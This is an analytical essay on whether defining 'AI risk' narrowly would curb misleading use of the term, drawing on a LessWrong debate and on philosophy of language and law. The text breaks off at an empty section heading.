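# Would a Narrow Definition Stop a Risk Term from Being Misused? The Case of "AI Risk"

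## The dispute over what "AI risk" should mean

"AI risk" refers to the dangers that artificial intelligence may bring, but speakers disagree about which dangers it covers. Some researchers use it only for catastrophes that a powerful AI system causes without anyone intending them. Others include deliberate misuse by terrorists and dictators, or arms races between states, and in policy discussions the term can cover even a car crash. People who object to such broad use have proposed a narrow definition, one that excludes cases to which many speakers already apply the term. Critics reply that people who stretch a term will ignore its definition or bring the same confusion to the word that replaces it.

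Both positions appeared in early 2020 in a comment thread on LessWrong, a site with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had devoted issue 80 of his Alignment Newsletter to four conversations in which researchers, including himself, told the organisation AI Impacts why they were fairly optimistic. He titled the issue "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the far future.

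### The exchange

Wei Dai, a veteran contributor to the site, objected to the heading. Shah had just agreed with him that people might take less care over some dangers than others, such as dangers that spoil the long-term future without killing anybody soon. Dai therefore suggested that the heading should have referred to some forms of AI risk. Shah answered that he was optimistic about the other forms too. He added that AI Impacts had looked for people sceptical of AI risk, and all four had independently argued against the same risk, that of a technical accident that leaves an AI system working against its makers. Shah took this as "pretty strong evidence" of what people now understand the phrase to mean. Dai thought that the interviewers might have worded their question in a way that invited this answer, and that the four might not have been thinking of other dangers. He had used the phrase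 broadly for some time himself, and nobody had complained. Four interviewees are also a very small sample from which to infer how a whole community uses a phrase.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, wrote that "AI risk" is just a shorthand for "accidental technical AI risk". He was happy to add the two adjectives wherever people were confused, but he did not want the phrase to cover deliberate harm or philosophical failures, such as building an AI system on a mistaken account of what is good. He expected a broader definition to cause five harms. Listeners would no longer know what a speaker meant. The phrase would become a buzzword, as "the Singularity" (an older name for a runaway growth of machine intelligence) had. Journalists would illustrate it with the Terminator films, and could defend this by saying that researchers themselves used the phrase for many things. Outsiders would see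 different problems grouped together and conclude that work on any of them was equally worthwhile. Machine-learning researchers would come to distrust colleagues who used the same phrase as people frightened of the Terminator. To avoid these harms, Barnett proposed a community norm of using "AI risk" for technical accidents and a more precise term for everything else.

Dai began his reply with history. The earliest considered use he could find was the title of Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a post that opened a series on strategy, and he said that Muehlhauser had there defined the phrase as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". The words are in the post, but they do not form a definition. They occur in the opening sentence, where Muehlhauser asks readers to suppose that humanity faces this risk and also the chance of an AI-built utopia. Other parts of the post help Dai more.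 Muehlhauser asks how AI risk compares with "other existential risks", which makes it one of them, and he asks how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. An arms race is no technical fault, although it might matter chiefly because it makes technical faults likelier. (The phrase had critics even then, and from the opposite side: a LessWrong post of the same year, *Against "AI risk"*, complained that Muehlhauser's title fixed on AI before the analysis had begun.)

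He then addressed the five harms in turn. He didn't think a general phrase with a general meaning would make talk unclear, so long as speakers used specific phrases for specific dangers. He answered the worry about buzzwords by asking whether people could stretch the narrow term just as easily. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a definition to prevent careless use. But it shows only that a definition wouldn't prevent all misuse, and Barnett could have accepted that and still wanted one.

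Dai's reply about the Terminator was more damaging. A machine that turns on the people who built it is an accidental technical failure, though an unrealistic one, so a journalist could accept Barnett's definition and still use the image of the robot. If that is right, the broad definition isn't the cause of the distrust among machine-learning researchers either, and Dai answered that point by referring back to this one. To the objection that the broad term groups unequal risks together, he replied that technical accidents also differ in how much working on them achieves, so the narrow term would mislead outsiders in the same way. This argument is weaker, because every category has unequal members and a smaller category may still mislead less than a larger one.

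Dai also doubted that anyone could draw Barnett's line. He asked whether updateless decision theory, an account of how an ideal agent should choose, is a technical or a philosophical advance, and whether the same question can be answered for specifying what an all-powerful AI system should value. He saw another grey area between accident and intention. An AI system might use a wrong but convincing argument to persuade its users of a bad moral theory, and the users might then order it to do something terrible. Dai proposed reserving "AI risk" for all existential risks that AI causes. An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Dai granted that this was slightly broader than Muehlhauser's "extinction", but thought the change reasonable.

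Barnett said he was mostly convinced, chiefly by the history, but he still defended the effect of the two adjectives on an audience. He said that people who are told a problem is technical hold back from strong opinions until they have learned something about it, and that people who are told it is accidental are less inclined to take sides. He cited physicists who tire of laymen debating the interpretation of quantum mechanics as though it needed no physics. This argument differs from the five harms because it concerns how seriously listeners take a danger, and a speaker can get the benefit by using the adjectives without redefining "AI risk".

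Dai compared Barnett's definition to defining "apple" as "red apple", which uses the word being defined and then narrows it. Barnett conceded that this was troubling but pointed to "biorisk". Nobody wants that word to cover biodiversity loss or a zombie uprising, though both would be biological risks. Dai replied that "bio" there stands for "bioweapon", a sense he had found in a dictionary entry. Neither analogy decides much. Ordinary speech often uses a general word for its most discussed kind (a doctor who asks whether a patient drinks means alcohol), so the apple comparison shows only that Barnett's definition is awkward. Barnett made a more useful point when he admitted that he had not known what "bio" was short for. A listener who does not know the convention will build a meaning from the parts of the word. Barnett said he was beginning to think that the real fight should be about terms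 that do not explain themselves.

Dai said that the term had been broad from the beginning. He ended by asking whether Barnett had observed the uses he feared, and whether a narrower definition would have prevented them. Barnett was not sure that it would have, but he had often seen the term misunderstood. In his experience, the most common reaction to the phrase outside LessWrong and the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), and sometimes inside them, was to assume that the danger was not technical and not about accidents.

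This is only Barnett's impression, and it seems to conflict with Shah's claim that people who hear "AI risk" now think of technical accidents. Both may be right, because Shah was thinking of researchers and Barnett mostly of outsiders. If so, the people Barnett wanted to correct were the least likely to know of a norm agreed on LessWrong.

### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

Some of the trouble in the thread comes from the word "is" in Barnett's opening sentence, which can introduce either a reporting definition or a stipulative one. A reporting definition, like those in a dictionary, describes how people use a word and can be false. A stipulative definition sets how a word will be used from now on, as when a contract opens by fixing what "the premises" means. It cannot be false, though it can be confusing or useless, and others can decline to follow it. Philosophers call the study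 of which concepts we ought to use, and how to change them, conceptual engineering.

Barnett's sentence is worded as a report of how the term is used, but his five harms are reasons to adopt a particular definition. Dai's history of the term could refute the sentence as a report but not as a proposal, because a word's past use does not by itself oblige anyone to keep using it the same way. Barnett was nevertheless swayed by the history, and there is some sense in this, because changing an established meaning causes misunderstandings during the transition, and readers of older texts will continue to encounter the old sense.

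Shah said that he tried to use terms as other people used them, and was sceptical of deciding on definitions and then getting everyone else to adopt them. When Dai remarked that the disputants had two clear terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk", Shah answered that perhaps five readers of the comments had them and everyone else had a "confusing mishmash". Barnett teased him for inconsistency, since Shah had campaigned to replace "slow takeoff" with "continuous takeoff" ("takeoff" being the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). Shah replied that "slow takeoff" had no settled meaning, since some writers used it for development without sudden jumps and others for development lasting centuries. "AI risk", he thought, had a much more settled meaning. His position therefore allows new terms where usage is confused but not new definitions where it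 is settled, so the dispute depends on how settled the usage of "AI risk" is.

### Accidents, malicious use and what lies between

Accident risk is the risk that AI systems do harm nobody intended. Malicious use, often called "misuse risk" in the literature, is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the two in nearly the same way. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines misuse slightly more broadly, as any unethical use, with malice as the clearest case. Its example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes, and its example of misuse is faked video for political disruption.

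Dai relied on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article when he argued that "AI risk" already included deliberate harm. They call the division into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field", but they argue that it leaves out some dangers. For example, AI might help one state find another's missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its power to retaliate, might then strike first in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned or been misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such dangers structural because they arise from the situation in which AI places people.

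What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was the unintended result of a deliberate choice to accept danger. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, later criticized the same division as applied to existential risks.

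The article supports Dai less than he supposed, because it applies "AI risk" to car crashes and faked videos, while he applied it only to existential risks. His definition is therefore narrow too, since it excludes cases that many speakers already called "AI risk". Barnett limited the term by cause, and Dai limited it by severity. If terrorists used AI to exterminate humanity, that would be "AI risk" for Dai but not for Barnett. Voice-cloning fraud would be "AI risk" for neither of them, though it would fit the policy usage that Dai quoted. The Uber crash is harder to classify, because Barnett did not say how severe a technical accident has to be. Even Dai's definition may not cover a nuclear war that begins because AI made submarines easier to find, since that depends on how broadly "caused" is read.

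### Creep in two directions

Psychologists call the gradual broadening of a harm-related concept "concept creep." The word "bullying," for example, once brought to mind a stronger child who repeatedly and deliberately tormented a weaker one at school. Many people now also apply it to a single cruel remark or to leaving somebody out. This spread to milder cases is called vertical creep. People also apply the word to a manager who humiliates an employee and to strangers who hound someone online, which is horizontal creep, a spread to new kinds of cases. The two can happen separately, since bullying in an office may be as severe as bullying at school.

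The term "AI risk" would spread horizontally if it extended from technical accidents to malicious use or arms races, and vertically if it extended from extinction to fraud and traffic deaths. Barnett and Dai argued almost entirely about horizontal spread. They may not have disagreed at all about vertical spread, although that is the kind that most easily misleads listeners about how serious a danger the speaker means.

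### Four questions in one

Whether the meaning of "AI risk" has expanded depends on what the term meant earlier, and the two men started from different meanings. If it meant technical accidents, including terrorists expands it. But if it meant extinction caused by AI, it already covered terrorists, so Barnett's definition narrows it, and car crashes are the new addition.

A term's meaning can expand without doing damage. Term misuse, as distinct from the malicious use of AI, means applying a term in a way that misleads hearers about which danger the speaker means or how serious it is. Suppose a ministry announces a programme on "AI risk" and spends the money on tackling bias in hiring software. It misleads nobody if everyone concerned uses the phrase that way. But a charity would badly mislead its donors if it raised money for "AI risk" from people who were thinking of extinction and then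 spent it on the same work. The difference lies in what the audience expects, since the phrase is equally broad in both cases.

A harder question is whether a narrow definition would have prevented the misleading uses. Barnett did not claim that his would have, although he had every reason to. Examples of misunderstanding cannot settle the question, however many there are, because they show only that people went wrong without the definition. Answering it would require comparing people who had been given a definition with people who had not, or following a term from before it was narrowed until well afterwards.

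Concerns that a definition excludes still need a name. Barnett promised them "more precise terminology" but suggested none. Dai instead wanted a new shorthand for technical accidents, because he sympathised with people who work on them, find the full phrase tiresome to type, and may be tempted to write "AI risk". He did not supply one either. A possible term already existed, since *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* had urged the AI safety community in 2017 to amend its use of "AI risk" and to speak more often of "AI accidents". But a new name can lead to relabelling, in which the same confusion or dispute continues under another term. People who had argued over whether a rigged election counts as an AI risk could go on to argue over whether it counts as an AI accident.

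## How a definition could restrain usage, and how it could fail

Whether relabelling would defeat a narrow definition depends on how the definition was supposed to work. A definition has no effect until someone acts on it. Confused speakers might correct themselves, critics might hold a speaker to the definition, and officials might refuse money or permission to anyone whose case falls outside it.

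### What speakers, critics and officials gain

Confused speakers are the easiest to help because they want to be understood. Suppose a journalist reads that a foundation spends its money on "AI risk" and reports that it is trying to make chatbots more polite. If the announcement had said that the term meant human extinction caused by AI, she would probably have avoided the mistake, even with no penalty for misusing the term. But she has to see the definition before she writes. A sentence beside the term in the announcement will therefore do more than a norm agreed on a forum she has never visited, though she may forget even that sentence by her next article.

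Critics can quote a published definition. A donor to the charity that raises money to prevent extinction but spends it on bias in hiring software might protest that this isn't AI risk. The charity can answer that it is, because many people use the phrase that way, and the two end up arguing about what the phrase means. If the charity has published a definition, the donor can quote it, and the charity must either admit the mismatch or announce that it has changed its purpose. A definition can therefore restrain insincere speakers as well as confused ones, but only if they have accepted it and care what their readers think. A minister who never agreed to a researchers' definition can ignore it when someone quotes it to him.

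Officials can enforce a definition without persuading anyone to agree with it. For example, a funding agency that defines "AI risk" in its call for proposals can return an application that falls outside the definition. But the agency's power covers only its own documents, so rejected applicants can still describe their work as AI risk in the newspapers.

### When a line holds

All this assumes that people will respect the line once it is drawn. Lawyers have long debated that question as the problem of the slippery slope. When the village of Skokie, Illinois, tried to keep a Nazi group from marching, a federal court struck down its ordinance. The judges reasoned that an exception for speech that inflicts "psychic trauma" might grow to cover speech that causes anger, then unrest, then mere dispute. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, use the case to show that slippery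 slope arguments predict which arguments people will later accept.

Frederick Schauer's "Slippery Slopes" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1985) gave the discussion the terms "instant case," for the decision at hand, and "danger case," for the feared later decision. Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (1992) restates his view that a true slippery slope argument concedes that the instant case is harmless in itself but claims that it makes the danger case more likely. It must also be possible to distinguish the two cases in words; otherwise, the problem is that the original principle was too broad. Schauer's example is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb, justified on the ground that publication could endanger the public. That justification also covers much speech that ought to be free, such as arguments about the dangers of seat belts. Defining AI risk as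 "harm from AI systems" has the same fault, because the definition includes car crashes from the start.

A slippery slope in Schauer's sense therefore begins where a usable distinction exists but people may fail to keep to it. He compares people who lay down principles to people who are giving up smoking and keep no cigarettes in the house. Both expect moments when they will be unwilling or unable to apply a distinction they now understand and favour. A definition agreed before anyone is fighting over a budget could serve the same purpose. However, Schauer thought many slippery slope claims were greatly exaggerated. The Incidental Economist, a blog that quotes him to this effect, adds the example of the power to tax. A government could in theory use it to take everyone's whole income, but no government has a reason to, so there is no slope. On this account, a line is most likely to hold when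 ordinary users can understand it and few of them gain by crossing it. A good drafter can make the line clear, but it is harder to remove the gains from crossing it, since "AI risk" can attract money and attention, and people whose work lies just outside the line have a reason to want it moved.

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses a broader definition that covers every situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will later take decision B, which you oppose. The law professor Rick Hills had mocked such fears by saying that a slope has "conceptual ledges", natural places for the mind to rest. Simple Justice's *Slip Sliding Away* (2008) quotes Volokh's answer that people can nearly always draw a distinction but may still fail to do so. Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation.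 Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state grants. It might look too trivial to resist, or give supporters of gun control momentum for their next bill. If it is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will then defend them. The police would also know from the records which houses to visit.

Much of this applies to words too. Suppose a conference on extinction caused by AI accepts one paper on voice-cloning fraud. Some who read the programme will infer that fraud belongs under the heading. The next paper goes only a little further, so anyone who objects looks petty. Researchers who study biased hiring software can fairly ask why fraud was accepted and their work was not. Once there are many newcomers, they help write the next call for papers. The organisers may also tire of sorting submissions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration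 Cost Slippery Slopes*, an extract from the same article, notes that the United States Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to apply. A definition that depends on whether anyone intended the harm makes this kind of fatigue more likely, because outsiders often can't discover what people intended. A limit based on the number of deaths would be easier to apply.

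People also tend to remember the reason for a rule but forget its limits, as The Volokh Conspiracy observes about court decisions and intellectual property law. Readers of a careful definition of AI risk may remember the idea that AI could do terrible harm but forget the word "unintended".

Courts are an imperfect analogy for how a definition restrains usage. Agoraphilia's *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* (2005) points out that precedent holds judges to earlier decisions but, where a term is vague, also lets a series of small steps lead very far from the original case. A conference organiser does not have to follow last year's programme and can refuse the next paper. But there is no higher court to restore a word's old meaning once the public has stopped using it.

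Extending a term by similarity causes problems because things are alike only in some respect. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of an orange, which is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana, which is like a cigar because both are long and thin. It doesn't follow that an orange is like a cigar. Speakers can extend "AI risk" in the same way. A machine that destroys humanity through a design fault resembles a self-driving car that crashes through a design fault, and the crash resembles a fraud in that both injure ordinary people today. A definition that states its purpose makes it easier to notice when the basis of comparison has changed. If the purpose is to single out threats to humanity's survival, the definition excludes the crash, whatever it has in common with the catastrophe.

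Rizzo and Whitman also discuss what they call the automaton objection, that slippery slope arguments treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing. The objection has some weight for a word, since each speaker decides anew how to use it. Enoch (2001) argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that these arguments rely on our being bad at keeping distinctions, and that people who are bad at that will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from poor ones. Anyone who proposes a narrow definition because speakers can't keep accidents and fraud apart should worry that the same speakers won't keep to the definition.

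A definition can set a default rather than exclude cases outright. Rizzo and Whitman's list of ways to cope with a slippery slope includes an arbitrary stopping point and a presumption that puts the burden of persuasion on one side. Applied to "AI risk", a presumption would mean that the phrase refers to extinction unless the speaker says otherwise. Speakers could still use it for fraud by adding a few words, so they would have less reason to resist the definition. Who draws the line also matters. Mayo describes a mother who is tempted to quiet her child by letting him choose a chocolate bar at the checkout, but hesitates because he may then think he has a say in what she buys. Similarly, a group that defines "AI risk" claims an authority that it or its successors can use to change the meaning again.

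### Cases that nobody foresaw

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write a definition that settles every case. In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off an unknown kind of radiation. People seldom hesitate over whether to call something gold, so the word isn't vague in the way that "heap" is. But something new could make them hesitate, and Waismann called this possibility open texture. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he thought a definition of an empirical term always stays incomplete because any description of the things it applies to stays incomplete. "Mother", for example, was a definite word until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring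 it up.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that such difficulties arise because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they fail to foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted to keep the park quiet and had motor cars in mind, but had not decided whether quiet mattered more than children's enjoyment of toy cars.

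The same thing could happen to a definition of AI risk as a catastrophe that AI systems cause without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies set AI systems to trade grain, each system does exactly what its owner asked, and together they drive up prices until millions starve. Nobody intended the famine, but neither system malfunctioned. Whether this counts depends on whether the people who wrote the definition meant to cover engineering faults or all unintended deaths, and they may never have considered the question. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, holds that even a precisely defined term stays open to reinterpretation when a case arises that nobody has tested it against. He thinks a slope becomes slippery when people in such a grey area lose control and can no longer stop.

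Yet gaps at the edge don't make a rule useless. Hart insisted on a core of settled cases, and a park-keeper can turn away lorries without deciding whether toy cars count as vehicles. Rizzo and Whitman add that every rule leaves out an endless number of features. A rule that makes the driver behind liable for a rear-end collision leaves out the colour of the cars and whether the radio was on, and it could not guide anyone if it included everything. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. The distinction matters for AI because, if investigators can't tell whether an operator intended a disaster, the definition of "accident" may be clear and only the facts missing, in which case better drafting would not help.

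Open texture is a poor explanation of the misleading uses that started the argument. Bias in hiring software clearly falls outside "human extinction caused by AI". A speaker who presents hiring bias as an extinction risk has ignored the definition and would have ignored a longer one too.

### Words that keep their force

The work of Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher of ethics, partly explains why someone might want to ignore a definition. He held that many words carry emotional force as well as descriptive content, and that one can change without the other. Stevenson (1938), *Persuasive Definitions*, uses the word "culture" as its example. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* reproduces a version in which two people discuss a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education, conversation and reading, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination,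 sensitivity and originality, and says that he has a deeper culture than most of us. The second speaker has changed what counts as culture but still uses the word as praise. Aberdein (1998), *Persuasive Definition*, describes what Stevenson identified as a suspect form of moral argument.

"AI risk" works the same way, except that it conveys alarm instead of praise. If people learned to fear the phrase when it meant extinction, someone who applies it to clumsy customer-service software evokes a fear that the software doesn't warrant. A new definition doesn't remove the temptation to do this, because the phrase still alarms people. It can even create a temptation to misuse the phrase in the other direction. A company might define AI risk as human extinction, note that its product won't cause extinction, and advertise the product as free of AI risk. Despite the narrow definition, the advertisement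 would be thoroughly misleading, since customers would take it to rule out fraud and faulty advice too.

Stevenson did not regard all persuasion as trickery, and people who notice a persuasive definition can answer it with one of their own. Such a definition is easier to notice when the old one is in print. The first speaker in the conversation about culture could say, "You have changed the subject", and a reader could check. A frightening word will also gradually lose its emotional force if enough people apply it to minor troubles. That makes misuse less effective, but it also leaves the word weaker for people who need it to describe an actual catastrophe.

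### A word as a prize

W. B. Gallie's "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) describes disputes in which every side may be arguing honestly. Gallie imagined a sport in which teams play in different styles, one relying on speed and another on accuracy, and no referee names the champions. Each team's supporters claim that their side deserves the title because it plays the game as it should be played. He thought that people contest "art", "democracy" and "social justice" in the same way. They use such a word to praise a complex achievement whose parts they rank differently, each side knows that others contest its use, and all of them appeal to some admired original. A definition can't end the dispute because any side that accepted a rival's definition would give up its own claim to the word. Gallie saw some good in this, because he believed that the competition could improve every side's arguments.

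If "AI risk" were a concept of this kind, opponents of a narrow definition would see it as an attempt by its proponents to settle the dispute in their own favor. They would have some reason to, because when a funder decides which dangers count as "AI risk", researchers who study other dangers may lose both standing and money. Those researchers are unlikely to accept that the definition was only meant to make the term clearer.

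But Gallie's account fits "AI risk" only loosely, because he was writing about achievements and a risk isn't one. "AI safety" would be a better candidate, since people hope to achieve it and disagree about how to recognise it. People can also agree on a word's meaning for one purpose while still disputing it in general. Election observers, for example, use checklists of what makes a vote free and fair. The checklists haven't settled what democracy is, but they let an observer report a stuffed ballot box, and the government that stuffed it can't excuse itself by saying that the meaning of democracy is disputed.

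### Two claims under one name

A definition can also fail because a speaker accepts it only when it suits him. Nicholas Shackel described this manoeuvre in "The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology" (2005) and named it the motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was the pleasant land around the castle, which was hard to defend, and the motte was a mound with a cramped but safe tower on it. In argument, the bailey is a bold claim and the motte is a modest one that sounds like it. The speaker makes the bold claim until somebody attacks it, retreats to the modest one, and returns to the bold one when the attacker has gone. Shackel was criticising academic postmodernists, but the same pattern occurs in other arguments.

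A campaigner might say that AI risk is the gravest problem of the decade and that parliament must pass his bill this year, and his audience would think of extinction. When an economist asks for evidence, the campaigner replies that AI systems have obviously harmed people already, and mentions some frauds and a car crash. The economist can't deny this, but at the next meeting the campaigner is talking about extinction again.

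A definition might make this worse by giving the speaker a more respectable claim to retreat to. An institute whose glossary defines AI risk soberly can point to the glossary whenever anyone complains about its posters. But a critic can also use the glossary to test the posters, by replacing the term with its definition. "AI risk already costs firms millions" becomes "human extinction caused by AI already costs firms millions", which nobody will defend. The test works only when speaker and audience have the same definition before them, preferably in the same document. It also can't be applied to a group of speakers. If some campaigners make only the modest claim and others only the bold one, they may all be honest, and only a listener who treats them as one speaker would see a retreat.

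### Nobody owns a public word

Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language, raises a more general doubt in *Fixing Language* (2018), a book about conceptual engineering. He argues that a word's meaning depends largely on things outside any speaker's head, such as its history, the things people first applied it to, and how a whole community keeps using it. (People could talk about gold for centuries before anyone knew what it was made of.) Nobody controls these influences or understands them well enough to predict their joint effect, so someone who announces a new definition may fail to change the meaning, or may change it in a way he didn't intend. Cappelen still expects us to keep trying to improve our concepts, and he does not ask us to stop.

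If he is right, nobody can make the public use "AI risk" narrowly by publishing a definition, however good. This weakens the case for definitions less than it seems to, because a definition can be useful without changing the public meaning, as long as it helps particular readers understand particular documents. People can understand a word used in an unusual sense if the speaker tells them what he means by it. Parliament can define a term for one Act, and an editor can define it for one journal, even if everyone else uses it differently. Barnett proposed a local norm of this kind for LessWrong.

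A definition can control how a term is used within a statute or a journal, but journalists also read Acts of Parliament, and papers circulate outside the journals that defined their terms. Readers who have never seen the definition will assume the public meaning, so using the word in its narrow sense may mislead them, even though it prevents misunderstanding among insiders.

### Doing without the word

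Perhaps, then, speakers should leave the word out and say what they mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, recommended this in "Taboo Your Words" (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a thing without using the most obvious words for it. His example is a dispute over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says that nobody hears it. Each can accept the other's claim, so they have nothing left to argue about.

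The philosopher David Chalmers developed a similar method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). When two people disagree over a sentence and suspect that one of its words is the cause, they stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is substantive. If they can't, that is evidence that the dispute was verbal, although the method may fail where people lack other words for what they mean. Applying the method to the 2020 exchange removes the question of what AI risk "is" and leaves the factual question of which vocabulary would mislead fewer people.

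Replacing the term with a description of what the speaker means clears up honest confusion better than a definition does. It requires no agreed meaning and no rule to remember, and the listener need not have heard of either. It also blocks the trick Stevenson described, because the speaker can no longer rely on the alarm attached to the term. If "Our software sometimes ranks women below equally qualified men" alarms people, it does so because of the problem it describes. But the method needs the speaker's cooperation. A campaigner who benefits from ambiguity will refuse, though his refusal may be the most informative response a critic can get from him. The replacement words may also need replacing, because two people who have given up "AI risk" can go on to misunderstand each other over "cause" or "intend".

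Laws and institutions eventually need names. An agency needs a name to use in public and in its budget. A court needs fixed wording that people can cite when it decides whether a case falls under a provision, and a researcher looking for earlier work needs a term that earlier authors also used. Drafters could write out the full description every time, but somebody would eventually abbreviate it, and the abbreviation could then be misused in the same ways as the old term. The practical choice in these settings is therefore between a defined name and an undefined one. Chalmers accepts that disputes about words can matter in practice, and a dispute over the name of a legal category matters to anyone who could be imprisoned under that category.

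### Counting across every label

Even if a definition works on some speakers, counting only misuses of the original term can make it look much more effective than it is. Suppose that in one year people use "AI risk" misleadingly 100 times, 60 times through confusion and 40 times as a strategy. Researchers then publish a narrow definition. The speakers behind 30% of the confused uses adopt it, which removes 18 cases and leaves 82. The strategists ignore it until critics begin to quote it at them. They then move 20 of their 40 uses to a new term, such as "AI harm", and mislead their audiences just as before. A count of "AI risk" alone would show 62 misleading uses, although there are still 82 across both terms.

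| Invented example | Under the old word | Under the new word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the definition | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After some confused speakers adopt it | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| After half the strategic uses move | 62 | 20 | 82 |

The definition prevented 18 misleading uses, reducing the total from 100 to 82. Another 20 continued under a different label. Somebody who counts only the old word will therefore report a fall from 100 to 62 and credit the definition with preventing 38 misleading uses, more than half of which were only relabelled. The definition was still worth having, so the example does not support the claim that definitions achieve nothing.

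The result depends heavily on how many misleading uses are confused and how many are strategic. With 40 confused uses and 60 strategic ones, the same rate of adoption would remove only 12. Clearing up confusion can remove only the confused uses, so in the original example 40 misleading uses would remain if every confused speaker adopted the definition and every strategist ignored it. Critics and officials could reduce strategic uses by quoting the definition. If they stopped ten in the original example, the total left would fall from 82 to 72, but this would be a real gain only if the same misleading claims did not reappear under another name.

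To test for relabelling, an investigator should therefore count misleading uses under all labels together, before and after the definition is introduced. The investigator should sample statements about the dangers of AI, whatever terms they use, and check whether the speaker could support what the audience took each one to mean. A search for "AI risk" would miss the strategists who had switched to "AI harm", and a search for both would miss those who had switched to a third term. The investigator should also measure the share of statements that are misleading, because talk about AI has grown so much that their number could rise while their share fell. Since usage changes for many reasons, a fall in that share is better evidence that the definition worked if comparable speakers who never saw it show no such fall.

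Whether a use of "AI risk" is misleading should be judged by what its audience takes it to mean, not by the new definition. If the definition were the standard, every broad use would become an error on the day of publication, including uses that everyone present understood, and the count of misleading uses would jump although no hearer was any worse informed. The count would also miss some uses that do mislead. A speaker who adopts the definition and uses "AI risk" for extinction alone, before an audience that takes it to include fraud, may mislead the whole room, and that use should be counted too.

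## Whether the broad meaning is a misuse at all

A narrow definition of "AI risk" is worth having only if the broad meaning does some harm, and advocates of the narrow definition have to show that it does. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) map the widening of "safety" but decline to say whether it is progress or regress. Others have taken sides, though mostly about "AI safety", the name of the field that tries to reduce the dangers. The question is nearly the same, because anyone who decides what the field covers also decides which dangers it treats as AI risk.

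### Separate names for separate problems

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, collected the main complaints for the news site Semafor. Yudkowsky told him that keeping AI systems from killing everyone and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans are different projects and need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. A bank can compare its software's decisions on past applications, correct the fault and compensate the people it wronged, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Someone who thinks of both problems as "safety" may apply a habit that suits loans, such as waiting for complaints, to extinction risk, where it would be fatal.

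Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which has long been concerned with existential risk. He advised people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. This is similar to Yudkowsky's older advice to drop a disputed word.

Albergotti's own argument is about institutions. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all that, he says, and the people who guard against AI-designed bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for making image generators reflect ethnic diversity. He also feared that a fight over diversity would damage the work on bioweapons. Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers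 as Black, and an attendee at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told him of a worry that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

OSHA can leave discrimination alone because the United States has an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with it, so the OSHA comparison supports a narrow remit only where another body handles the rest. The comparison is also about how to divide work between offices, which doesn't settle what "AI safety" means. A government could give bioweapons and image generators to two separate offices and still call both AI safety offices, much as surgeons and psychiatrists work in separate departments and both practise medicine.

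Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for the work against it in order to kill that work. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, likewise called the confusion purposeful. Neither man offered evidence of intent. David Krueger, who belongs to the community that worries about extinction, gives a different account in *Alignment and safety part one*. He says people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make the concern with extinction respectable, by including such things as self-driving cars that don't crash. If he is right, Yudkowsky's allies did some of the broadening themselves, though others may still have stretched the term later with hostile intent.

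### Was the narrow meaning the new one?

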